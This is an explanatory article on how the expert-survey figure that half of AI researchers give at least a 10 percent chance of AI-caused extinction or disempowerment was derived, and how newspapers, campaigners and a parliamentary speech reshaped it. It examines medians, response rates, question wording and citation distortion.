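# How a single figure from an expert survey spreads through AI policy debate

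## What a survey figure says and how repetition can change it

The statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI originated in a 2022 survey and has since appeared in newspapers, campaigns and parliaments. It is a risk figure, meaning a single number, usually a percentage, offered as the size of a danger. Some risk figures come from counting, as when an insurer works out the chance of a house fire from records of many houses and fires. Nobody has such records for a disaster that has never happened, so the number has to come from people's judgement. A survey is one way to collect those judgements, and its result is a summary of opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later round of the same survey and cautions that the respondents are experts in AI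 research, not in forecasting.

### Eleven answers

One set of survey answers can be reported in many different sentences. Suppose that in 2022 a newspaper asks eleven dam engineers how likely a certain dam is to fail or need emergency repair if the town raises the level of the reservoir. Their answers, in percent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 90.

The median is the middle answer in the row, here the sixth, which is 5 percent. The engineer who gave it is the median respondent, and at least half of the group answered 5 percent or higher. The mean is the ordinary average. The answers add up to 193, and dividing by eleven gives about 18 percent. If the engineer at the end of the row had said 20 instead of 90, the mean would fall to about 11 percent, but the median would not change.

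A reporter could truthfully write "The median is 5 percent," "The mean is about 18 percent" or, if one engineer counts as some, "Some experts say 90 percent." "Five percent of engineers expect it" would be false, because the newspaper asked the eleven engineers for probabilities, not for a yes or no. The false sentence is also the mildest of the four. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), by AI Impacts, the organisation that runs the AI survey, warns readers against the same mistake and notes that the mistaken version would be much less alarming than the real result.

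A fifth sentence matters most for the 10 percent figure: "nearly half of the engineers see at least a 10 percent chance." Five of the eleven do, so a median of 5 percent and a headline about 10 percent can both correctly describe the same answers. The AI survey had a similar result on one question in 2022, when the median was 5 percent, the mean was 14 percent, and nearly half of the respondents gave 10 percent or more. A claim that half of the experts say "at least 10 percent" can therefore rest on a median of 10 percent, or on rounding "nearly half" up to "half" when the median is 5 percent.

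### Who answers, and which wording they see

Suppose the newspaper had written to 66 engineers to get its eleven replies. The response rate, meaning the share of invited people who took the survey, would be one in six, or 17 percent. If the 55 who didn't reply hold the same mix of views, the median of 5 percent stands. If all 55 think the chance is 1 percent, the median for the whole 66 is 1 percent, and the published figure is five times too high. This error is called non-response bias, and it arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. The eleven answers and the response rate are the same in both cases, so a low response rate leaves room for bias but doesn't show how much there is.

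About 15 percent of those invited took the 2023 AI survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods compares this with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26 percent and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 percent. By that comparison 15 percent is normal, but 85 percent of the invited researchers still did not respond. Organisers can check from their own data whether people skipped particular questions. Few did here; on average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. To learn about the people who never began the survey, organisers need evidence beyond the survey answers.

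The other source of trouble is wording. Asking the same question in a different way can change the answers, which is called a framing effect. In the AI survey, the organisers asked some respondents in how many years a milestone would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and asked others how probable it was within a given number of years. Both questions read points off the same probability curve, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey in the series, calls them logically equivalent apart from the points they sample. But in 2023, when respondents were asked about machines that outperform people at every task, answers to the first version put the 50 percent mark 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away.

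The way a survey asks a question can greatly change the probability of disaster that respondents give. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it undermines the survey. Even so, anyone who quotes a small probability should check how the survey presented the question.

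To test whether wording changes answers, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Apart from the wording, the groups then differ only by chance, so with enough people in each, a large gap between their answers can be attributed to the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI survey's extinction question. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the question included an extra word in brackets ("unimpeded"), respondents picked ranges instead of giving their own numbers, and more than two years had passed. Without random assignment, there is no way to tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

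Random assignment also confuses readers because each version of a question reaches only part of the sample. Someone who notices that about a quarter of respondents answered a particular question on extinction may conclude that the rest refused, when they saw one of two other versions.

### Six changes, and a test

The newspaper's full result would be: "In 2022, eleven dam engineers who answered our survey gave a median 5 percent chance that the dam will fail or need emergency repair if the town raises the reservoir." Few people would repeat all of that, and each omission or replacement changes the claim in a different way.

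Each of these changes has a counterpart in a study of two numbers from outside the field of risk. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected 3,693 documents that make, or are cited for, the claims that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 percent of freshwater withdrawals. These documents most often cite Aquastat, a database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

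| Change | The dam sentence afterwards | Counterpart in the irrigation figures, from Puy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition or hedge | "The dam has a 5 percent chance of failing or needing emergency repair." | "40–45 percent" becomes "40 percent" |
| Changed outcome | "… a 5 percent chance that the dam will fail …" | A share of calories becomes a share of food; water withdrawn becomes water consumed |
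| Changed population | "Engineers give a median of 5 percent …" | Aquastat's grain data cover about a quarter of countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas; the claim is about the world |
| Changed statistic | "Five percent of engineers expect …" | Only a weighted average of Aquastat's national figures comes near 70 percent; the plain mean and the median are far off |
| Lost date | The same sentence in 2026, in the present tense | Aquastat has carried its grain values forward since 1995 without an update |
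| Lost source | "Experts say there is a 5 percent chance …" | At least six documents cite a 2014 UN report for the 40 percent; the number is not in it |

Repetition can make a claim sound more certain or less certain. Along 9 percent of the citation paths (chains of references from one document to the next), a hedged claim came to be stated as fact, and along about 8 percent, a claim stated as fact acquired a hedge.

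Shortening a survey answer is often harmless, as long as the original respondents would still recognise it as their answer. The dam engineers would not mind if a reporter wrote "1 in 20" for 5 percent. (This form can confuse readers, though. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500.) But an engineer who had emergency repairs in mind would object to "the dam will fail". Similarly, the AI survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts concedes that shortening this to "risk of extinction" can mislead, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

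A median summarises a group's answers, so the engineer who said 0 will not recognise 5 percent as a personal view. For a statistic like this, the test is whether the eleven, after seeing all the answers, would agree that the sentence describes those answers. They would accept "more than half of us said 5 percent or more" and reject "5 percent of us expect it".

A survey figure repeated without its date may still match what respondents said at the time, but their answers may have changed since. In the AI survey, the year by which respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, so a single year can matter. If the source is missing too, the sentence may still be accurate, but readers can't check who was surveyed or what they were asked.

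### Terms for how a claim spreads

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the references behind one claim about a muscle disease. Such a map, called a citation network, links each document that states a claim to the documents it cites for that claim. Greenberg named three distortions that a network can reveal.

- Citation bias is citing work that supports a claim and passing over work that weakens it.
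- Amplification is growth in the number of documents that repeat a claim without adding data on it. In the irrigation networks, between 60 and 80 percent of citation paths ended in a document that had no data for the number or did not contain it.
- Invention is support that citation itself creates. One paper offers a hypothesis, the next cites it as fact, and no one has done an experiment in between.

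A relay is a document, such as a news story or an executive summary, that later users take a figure from instead of going to the original source. If the relay omits a condition attached to the figure, everyone who relies on it unknowingly repeats the error.

In an information cascade, people follow the choices of those before them and disregard their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines the term so that doing this is each person's best choice, which means a cascade can form even when nobody is foolish or careless. In an availability cascade, a term from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and doubting it in public becomes risky.

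### Does a number travel further than the argument behind it?

In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to argue that institutions make information portable by stripping away its context. He gives the example of a teacher grading an essay. The teacher's written comments depend on what teacher and student know of each other, so they mean little to a distant administrator. The letter grade means something to everybody because it leaves that context out.

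The experimental evidence is more mixed. People give more weight to information in numerical form when they make choices. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, 51.6 percent chose the better-rated hotel; with the formats reversed, 33 percent did. Memory, however, seems to favor stories over statistics. In the experiments reported in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73 percent within a day, compared with 33 percent for a story. Figures may still do well in politics because a speaker with a briefing note doesn't need to remember them, but that is a guess. None of these experiments compares the effect of a figure with the effect of the reasoning that produced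 it, so that question is still open.

Firmer evidence supports a narrower point, that claims survive retelling better than their caveats do. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had people listen to a short economic forecast and pass it on in a voice message. Other participants heard either the original or the retelling. Retelling reduced the effect of the forecast's content on listeners' beliefs about what it predicted by 34 percent, and the effect of its reliability on their beliefs about how far to trust it by 91 percent. Unreliable forecasts sounded more reliable after retelling, and reliable ones sounded less so. The pattern held when the forecast and the confidence in it were both given as percentages.

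Graeber and colleagues also give an example from outside the laboratory. The "4 percent rule" for spending retirement savings began as a finding in a 1994 paper. Its author had warned that the data were unrepresentative, and was later surprised at how fast the warning disappeared.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, the people who had retold the forecasts could still say how reliable the original had sounded, and they rated that information as no less important than the prediction. It just hadn't come to mind while they were talking. In a further experiment, participants saw a reminder on the recording screen to pass on both the prediction and its reliability, and the gap disappeared.

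## The survey of AI researchers: what was asked and what was answered

The 10 percent figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace has led all four rounds. Much of the questionnaire is about when machines will be able to do particular things, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and a handful of questions are about how badly things could go. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare results across years.

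### Who received the survey

The organisers email people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. These venues are mostly conferences, because most machine-learning research appears there. The 2022 round drew on people who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2021, half of whom were randomly assigned to another team's survey. AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists about 4,271 people contacted and 738 responses, or 17 percent. Some of those responses were partial, and Grace and colleagues count 536 people who finished.

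In October 2023 the organisers widened the pool to people who had published at five conferences or in one journal, and wrote to everyone whose address they could find. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 didn't work. The 2,778 people who responded were 15 percent of those with working addresses. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the whole sample, so the wider pool probably doesn't distort comparisons with the 2022 survey.

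In 2023 the organisers also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered about 1,000 people $50, or an equal donation to charity, and offered another group of the same size nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts' account of the 2022 round mentions no payment.

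The results of the 2024 round still appear to be unpublished, so the newest published answers date from October 2023. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. In June 2026 the *FAQ* by AI Impacts still listed them as "coming soon".

### Four questions about disaster

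To cover many topics in 15 minutes, the survey shows each person a random selection of questions. In 2023, everyone who completed it received two questions about disaster. One was the same for everyone, and the other was randomly chosen from three versions.

The question that went to everybody, here called the outcomes question, has been in the survey since 2016. Respondents are asked to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best is extremely good, with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are outcomes that are good overall, roughly neutral or bad overall.

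Looking back, Grace found it unclear how bad "extremely bad" was supposed to be, and so added two more explicit questions in 2022, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* explains. Both begin "What probability do you put on" and end "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes between:

- The general question has "future AI advances".
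- The control question has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

In 2023 the organisers added a question that repeats the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. The other questions set no deadline.

| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Outcomes ("extremely bad") | – | 5% | 9% | – |
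| 2022 | Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% |
| 2023 | Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 2022 medians and the 48 percent figure come from AI Impacts' results page. Grace and colleagues give the number of answers to each question, the means for the general and control questions, and the 2023 results. The "at least 50%" figure follows from the median of 10 percent. A dash means neither source gives the number.

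In 2023, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more, which helps lift the mean above the median. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put that chance at zero. On average, respondents in that survey gave the two good outcomes a combined chance of 50 percent and the two bad ones 31 percent.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean answer to that outcomes question returned to its 2016 level. Answers to the general and control questions hardly changed. The 2022 round, which people quote most often, therefore has the highest mean on the outcomes question.

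### Two sources for "half"

The sentence "half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance" could come from either of two results in the 2022 survey.

The median answer to the control question was 10 percent, so at least 81 of the 162 people who answered it gave 10 percent or more. On the outcomes question, nearly half (48 percent of 559 people, or about 268) gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10 percent.

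The control question covers disaster by one route, people losing control of AI, and includes no instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The outcomes question includes that instruction, but leaves the cause open and mentions extinction only as an example. If a newspaper reports a figure without naming the question, a reader who wants to check it has to guess which result it came from.

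The general question, which asks most directly about AI as a cause of extinction or disempowerment, had a median answer of 5 percent. The 2022 data therefore support the claim that "half of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance" just as well, and this claim has the advantage of holding for all four questions in 2023.

The words "at least" also matter, because many respondents may have answered exactly 10%, which was the median. Grace and colleagues write in their text that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, which excludes those respondents, but they label their chart of the same results "10% or higher", which includes them.

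### Why one median is twice the others

People tend to answer questions like these in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10 percent, and a small shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47 percent of those who saw the general question answered 10 percent or more, and the median was 5 percent. For the control question, 51 percent answered 10 percent or more, and the median was 10 percent. "Experts put it at 5 percent" and "experts put it at 10 percent" therefore sound like different findings even though the two sets of answers look much alike.

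The order is still odd. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances overall. Grace called the 2022 result "weirdly" high. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be chance. Its other suggested explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a picture in one's mind. This can make a detailed story seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

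The 2023 results make chance a poor explanation for the gap between the two questions. Four times as many people answered the control question as in 2022, and nearly nine times as many answered the general one, yet both medians stayed the same. The means differed too, at 19.4 percent for the control question and 16.2 percent for the general one. Based on the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. So the wording of the control question probably pushes answers up a little, whether or not representativeness is the reason.

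### Is 162 answers enough?

The 10 percent median from 2022 is based on answers from only 162 of the 738 respondents. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to the complaint that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions by pointing to 2023, when 95 percent of respondents answered at least one version. In 2022, only 311 people, or 42 percent, answered either of the two versions, so the complaint is stronger for that year.

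Using a small group chosen at random makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. For 162 people split evenly, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points. If the software had shown all 738 people the control question, the share answering 10 percent or more would probably have been between 42 and 58 percent, so "about half" would still be accurate. One exception to random assignment in 2022 was that people who had taken part in certain earlier surveys received the same questions again.

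A more serious worry is that people who think talk of extinction is silly may give up partway through the survey. Grace replies that about 95 percent of those who started the survey in 2023 finished it. Even if everyone who dropped out had been less worried than everyone who finished, the true median would be the 47th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent.

That reply doesn't apply to 2022, when 27 percent didn't finish. Under the same worst-case assumption, and if none of them reached the control question, the true median would fall at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers, and almost certainly below 10 percent. The assumption is extreme, since people abandon surveys because they are interrupted or bored. The better defence is that almost everyone finished the 2023 round, and it produced the same medians.

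### The people who stayed away

Non-response bias is a concern here because researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to take part.

The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire opened just as blandly, with a welcome to a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and a request for "current best guesses". People who opened the 2023 survey could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 left without answering anything.

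The 2023 emails did not fully disguise the survey, because they carried some of the organisers' names and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of press. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI. The logos made no systematic difference to response rates, though Grace said this was not a careful experiment.

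After the 2023 round the organisers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Grace and colleagues report several differences:

- People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee.
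- For people in Asia the figure was 84 percent.

Most of these gaps seem to matter little for the risk figures. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the pool. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so more answers from Asian researchers would, if anything, have raised the result. Among respondents with 1,000 or more citations, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, about the same as in the whole sample. The share was 48 percent among people with 20 or more years in their field.

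None of this shows what the non-respondents think about AI risk. Grace's best evidence on that is a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal". Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", which the survey illustrated with "It has come up in conversation a few times", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey just to warn about it.

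This is a good reply to the charge that campaigners produced the 5 percent median. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that sceptics stay away, because people who refuse on principle give no answers to compare. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve used it, and two of those mentioned consequences they feared from such research. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same median answer as the rest, the sample looks more representative, but it also becomes harder to say what expertise went into the number.

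Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a somewhat higher median, 9 percent. A table in the same paper shows a far bigger gap, with 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. They imply about 1,000 such answers from those two groups, but only about 1,030 people in the whole sample gave 10 percent or more. That would leave a couple of dozen among the roughly 970 people in between, so the medians are safer to quote.

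The survey's funding is another reason for suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and an organiser might want to please a funder who cares about AI risk. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias. Grace argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

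### A self-selected audience

The Harvard audience whose median answer fell in the 40–60 percent range gives some idea of what happens when respondents select themselves. They had come to a talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the adapted version of the general question before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, 2026). About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

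The respondents' mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80 percent range. Twenty-nine people had raised their answers and six had lowered theirs. Among the ten who called themselves experts on the arguments, nobody raised their answer and two lowered theirs, too few to show a trend.

The audience's median of around 50 percent was ten times the researchers' 5 percent, which shows how little a risk figure means without a description of the people who gave it. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, and the answer format may also have contributed. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey filled in an empty box, while the audience chose among seven ranges. The lowest range was "under 5 percent" and the middle one was 40–60 percent, and people sometimes take the middle of a list as the normal answer.

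### What "extinction or similar" covered

Grace deliberately made the questions broader than extinction, to include futures in which some people are still alive but humanity has permanently lost any say over what happens to it. So if a researcher answered 5 percent, nobody can tell from the answer how much of that was for everyone dying and how much was for something else.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the share for literal extinction may be low, partly because in Grace's experience AI researchers often say they are more concerned about other problems. The close match between answers to the outcomes question and the newer ones suggests that people who chose "extremely bad" had in mind something about as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it doesn't show which of the two.

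The distinction between extinction and the loss of human control may not matter much to someone deciding whether the danger deserves attention. It matters more to a reader who sees the phrase "risk of extinction" and pictures a particular chain of events, because the events that could end human control are not necessarily the ones that could kill everyone.

### Would another format give another number?

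Two of the survey's timing questions were similar but got very different answers. In the 2023 round, the date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they are nearly 70 years apart.

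By comparison, answers to the disaster questions were consistent, with medians of 5 or 10 percent whatever the wording. But respondents gave all of these answers as percentages, so the survey can't show how another format would have changed them. The "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that the format could matter enormously, although their respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. A fall of nearly six orders of magnitude, as in that experiment, would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

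Grace has several replies. A respondent who meant 0.0001 percent but felt obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally have entered 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also answered 10 or 50 percent, which are even harder to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. The experiment also does not show that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. And people who have thought a lot about AI have presumably come across other small risks, yet they give slightly higher numbers than the rest.

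The point about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but it doesn't address the possibility that respondents have no settled probability in mind and base their answers on the scale they are shown. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about AI risk is weaker still because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about it precisely because they are already worried. The organisers could test this directly by giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" version. Until someone does, it is unclear whether a result from the general public applies to people who work with probabilities for a living.

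Apart from that experiment, the wide disagreement among respondents is another reason not to treat the 5 or 10 percent figure as a measurement of the danger. Most of them must be far from the truth, wherever it lies, although the average of many poor guesses is sometimes a good one. Grace makes a more modest claim for the survey. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing a catastrophe, and the answers show that this is false, because many researchers gave the possibility a substantial probability. That holds even if their numbers are wrong, and Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for closer study.

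## How the 10 percent figure reached newspapers, campaigns and parliaments

AI Impacts put the results of its 2022 survey online that August. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster began to spread a few months later, Sundin writes in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact check for the website Warp News. According to Sundin, the claim gained momentum when Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk.

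Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, and gave the talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", in March 2023. BroBible quoted Harris's words in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. On 24 March, he and Raskin published an essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023). In April, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) repeated the essay's figure for readers in South Africa. Sundin quotes two more versions from that year, one from Harris's website and one from a *TIME* essay by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group. A surviving copy of Wikipedia's article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* from May 2023 also contains a version.

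The press covered the survey again in January 2024, when Grace and colleagues released their paper on the 2023 round. Three reports appeared on 4 January: the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), and Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), for the popular science site IFLScience. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* came out the same month, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) followed on 23 January.

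The two latest versions come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and from a speech by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger in Hansard (2026), the official record of the UK Parliament.

These thirteen statements are only examples, so they show how the wording can change but not how common each change is.

| Date | Speaker or outlet | Wording | Source given | What changed |
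|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Harris, in the talk | "50 percent of AI researchers believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance" | None in the quoted words | Outcome cut to extinction |
| 24 March 2023 | Harari and colleagues | "Half of those surveyed stated that there was a 10 percent or greater chance" | Link to AI Impacts' results | Loss of control dropped; 162 answers become "over 700" |
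| April 2023 | Stuff | "a 2022 survey with 700 AI academics and researchers" | The New York Times essay | "Over 700" becomes 700 |
| 2023 | Harris's website, quoted by Sundin | "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI" | None in the quoted words | Outcome cut to extinction |
| 2023 | Tegmark, quoted by Sundin | "half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance" | "A recent survey" | Loss of control, disempowerment and year dropped |
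| May 2023 | Wikipedia | "our inability to control AI will cause an existential catastrophe" | A 2022 survey, with footnotes | "Half" becomes "some", then "more than half" in brackets |
| 4 January 2024 | Washington Examiner | "AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction" | A survey, with a quotation from New Scientist | Superintelligence added |
| 4 January 2024 | FOX 9 | "almost 58% of respondents said there's a 5% chance of human extinction" | New Scientist | "At least" dropped |
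| 4 January 2024 | Felton | "The mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" | AI Impacts | Median becomes mean |
| January 2024 | Gizmodo | "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" | The paper, quoted but not named | Median becomes a forecast; two questions mixed |
| 23 January 2024 | IT Brew | "experts only offered an average estimate of 5%" | AI Impacts | Median becomes "average" |
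| About 2025 | The *If Anyone Builds It* site | "48 percent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 percent chance" | "a 2022 survey" | 559 answers become 738 |
| 29 January 2026 | Lord Strasburger | "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" | "A 2022 survey of AI researchers" | "Half" becomes "a majority"; superintelligence added |

Four of the thirteen direct readers to the survey by naming AI Impacts, linking to its results or quoting its paper. Three rely on another publication, and the other six mention an unnamed survey or give no source. The true count of those that direct readers to the survey may be higher than four, because a web page may link from words such as "a recent survey", and Wikipedia's sentence had footnotes.

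### Two versions from the same people

The talk and the New York Times essay came from some of the same people in the same month, but they changed the survey result in opposite ways. The 10 percent median came from the question about extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control AI. In the talk, Harris kept that cause ("our inability to control AI") but reduced the outcome to extinction. Harari and colleagues kept both outcomes, with disempowerment in brackets, but described the danger only as coming "from future A.I. systems", without the cause.

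Because the essay's sentence omits the cause, it reads like a report on the general question, which had a median of 5 percent. The essay paired the number from one question with wording close to the other's, and readers could notice this only by following the link.

The essay mentions disempowerment, which the talk omitted. This suggests that one of the essay's writers went back to the survey, or to fuller notes on it. A later retelling can be more accurate than an earlier one on one point and less accurate on another.

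The essay also misdescribed the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Only 162 people answered the control question, and the organisers had chosen them for their conference papers, regardless of employer. Sundin objects to both the number and the description. The larger number doesn't change the reported share, which is half either way, but it makes the evidence look more than four times as large as it was.

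Stuff published the essay's sentence almost unchanged, introducing it as the result of a survey of 700 people. Tegmark's version in *TIME* was the least detailed. It left out the loss of control and disempowerment, and replaced the year with "recent", which becomes less accurate as time passes.

BroBible's headline dropped even the 10 percent and said that "half" of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. That sounds worse than Harris's sentence, but taken literally it is milder than the survey result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 1 percent chance also believes it could happen. On the outcomes question in 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, so about three quarters thought it possible.

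Harris, Tegmark and the essayists all got the two numbers right, since half of those who answered the control question did say 10 percent or more. The errors are in how they described who answered, what would cause the disaster and what would count as one. This fits the retelling experiments by Graeber and colleagues, in which a prediction survived much better than the information about how far to trust it.

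### January 2024: from 10 percent to 5

When the 2023 results came out, the figure in the headlines fell from 10 percent to 5 percent. Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, described the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Someone who had read the New York Times in March 2023 and then saw these headlines could have concluded that researchers had become much less worried.

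The median answer stayed at 10 percent for the control question and 5 percent for the general question. The apparent drop in the headlines arose because essayists had used the 10 percent figure and most reporters used the 5 percent figure. Answers to the outcomes question did become less pessimistic, but that was a separate change.

Gizmodo reported a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable". The 5 percent came from the general question, which named no cause. The median answer to the question about uncontrollable AI was 10 percent. The New York Times essay had made the opposite mistake, reporting that 10 percent without the cause. Gizmodo also presented its figure as the chance of disaster according to the survey, though it went on to quote the researchers' warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

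Several of the errors that month made the result look milder:

- Felton called the 5 percent a mean, both for the general question and for the version with a 100-year limit. The actual means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent, about three times as high.
- IT Brew called it an "average estimate". The word can cover a median, but most people will think of the mean. The article also opened with mock relief that the estimate was "only" 5 percent.
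- A caption in Gizmodo's article said that "some researchers" gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction through loss of control. For the control question the share was 51 percent.

These three reporters may have replaced "median" because it is an unfamiliar word, choosing one that readers know. Scaremongering is a less likely explanation, because a reporter who wanted the most frightening accurate number could have used the mean, and none of them did. The replacement makes the result sound milder, because the real means were much higher than the medians.

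Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than 10 percent" where they meant 10 percent or more. Felton quoted their sentence accurately, so the error also reached IFLScience's readers.

The Washington Examiner and FOX 9 both drew on New Scientist's report. FOX 9 wrote that almost 58 percent of respondents "said there's a 5% chance", although its headline had "at least a 5% chance". Without "at least", it sounds as if most researchers gave the same number, when their answers ranged from zero to far above 5 percent.
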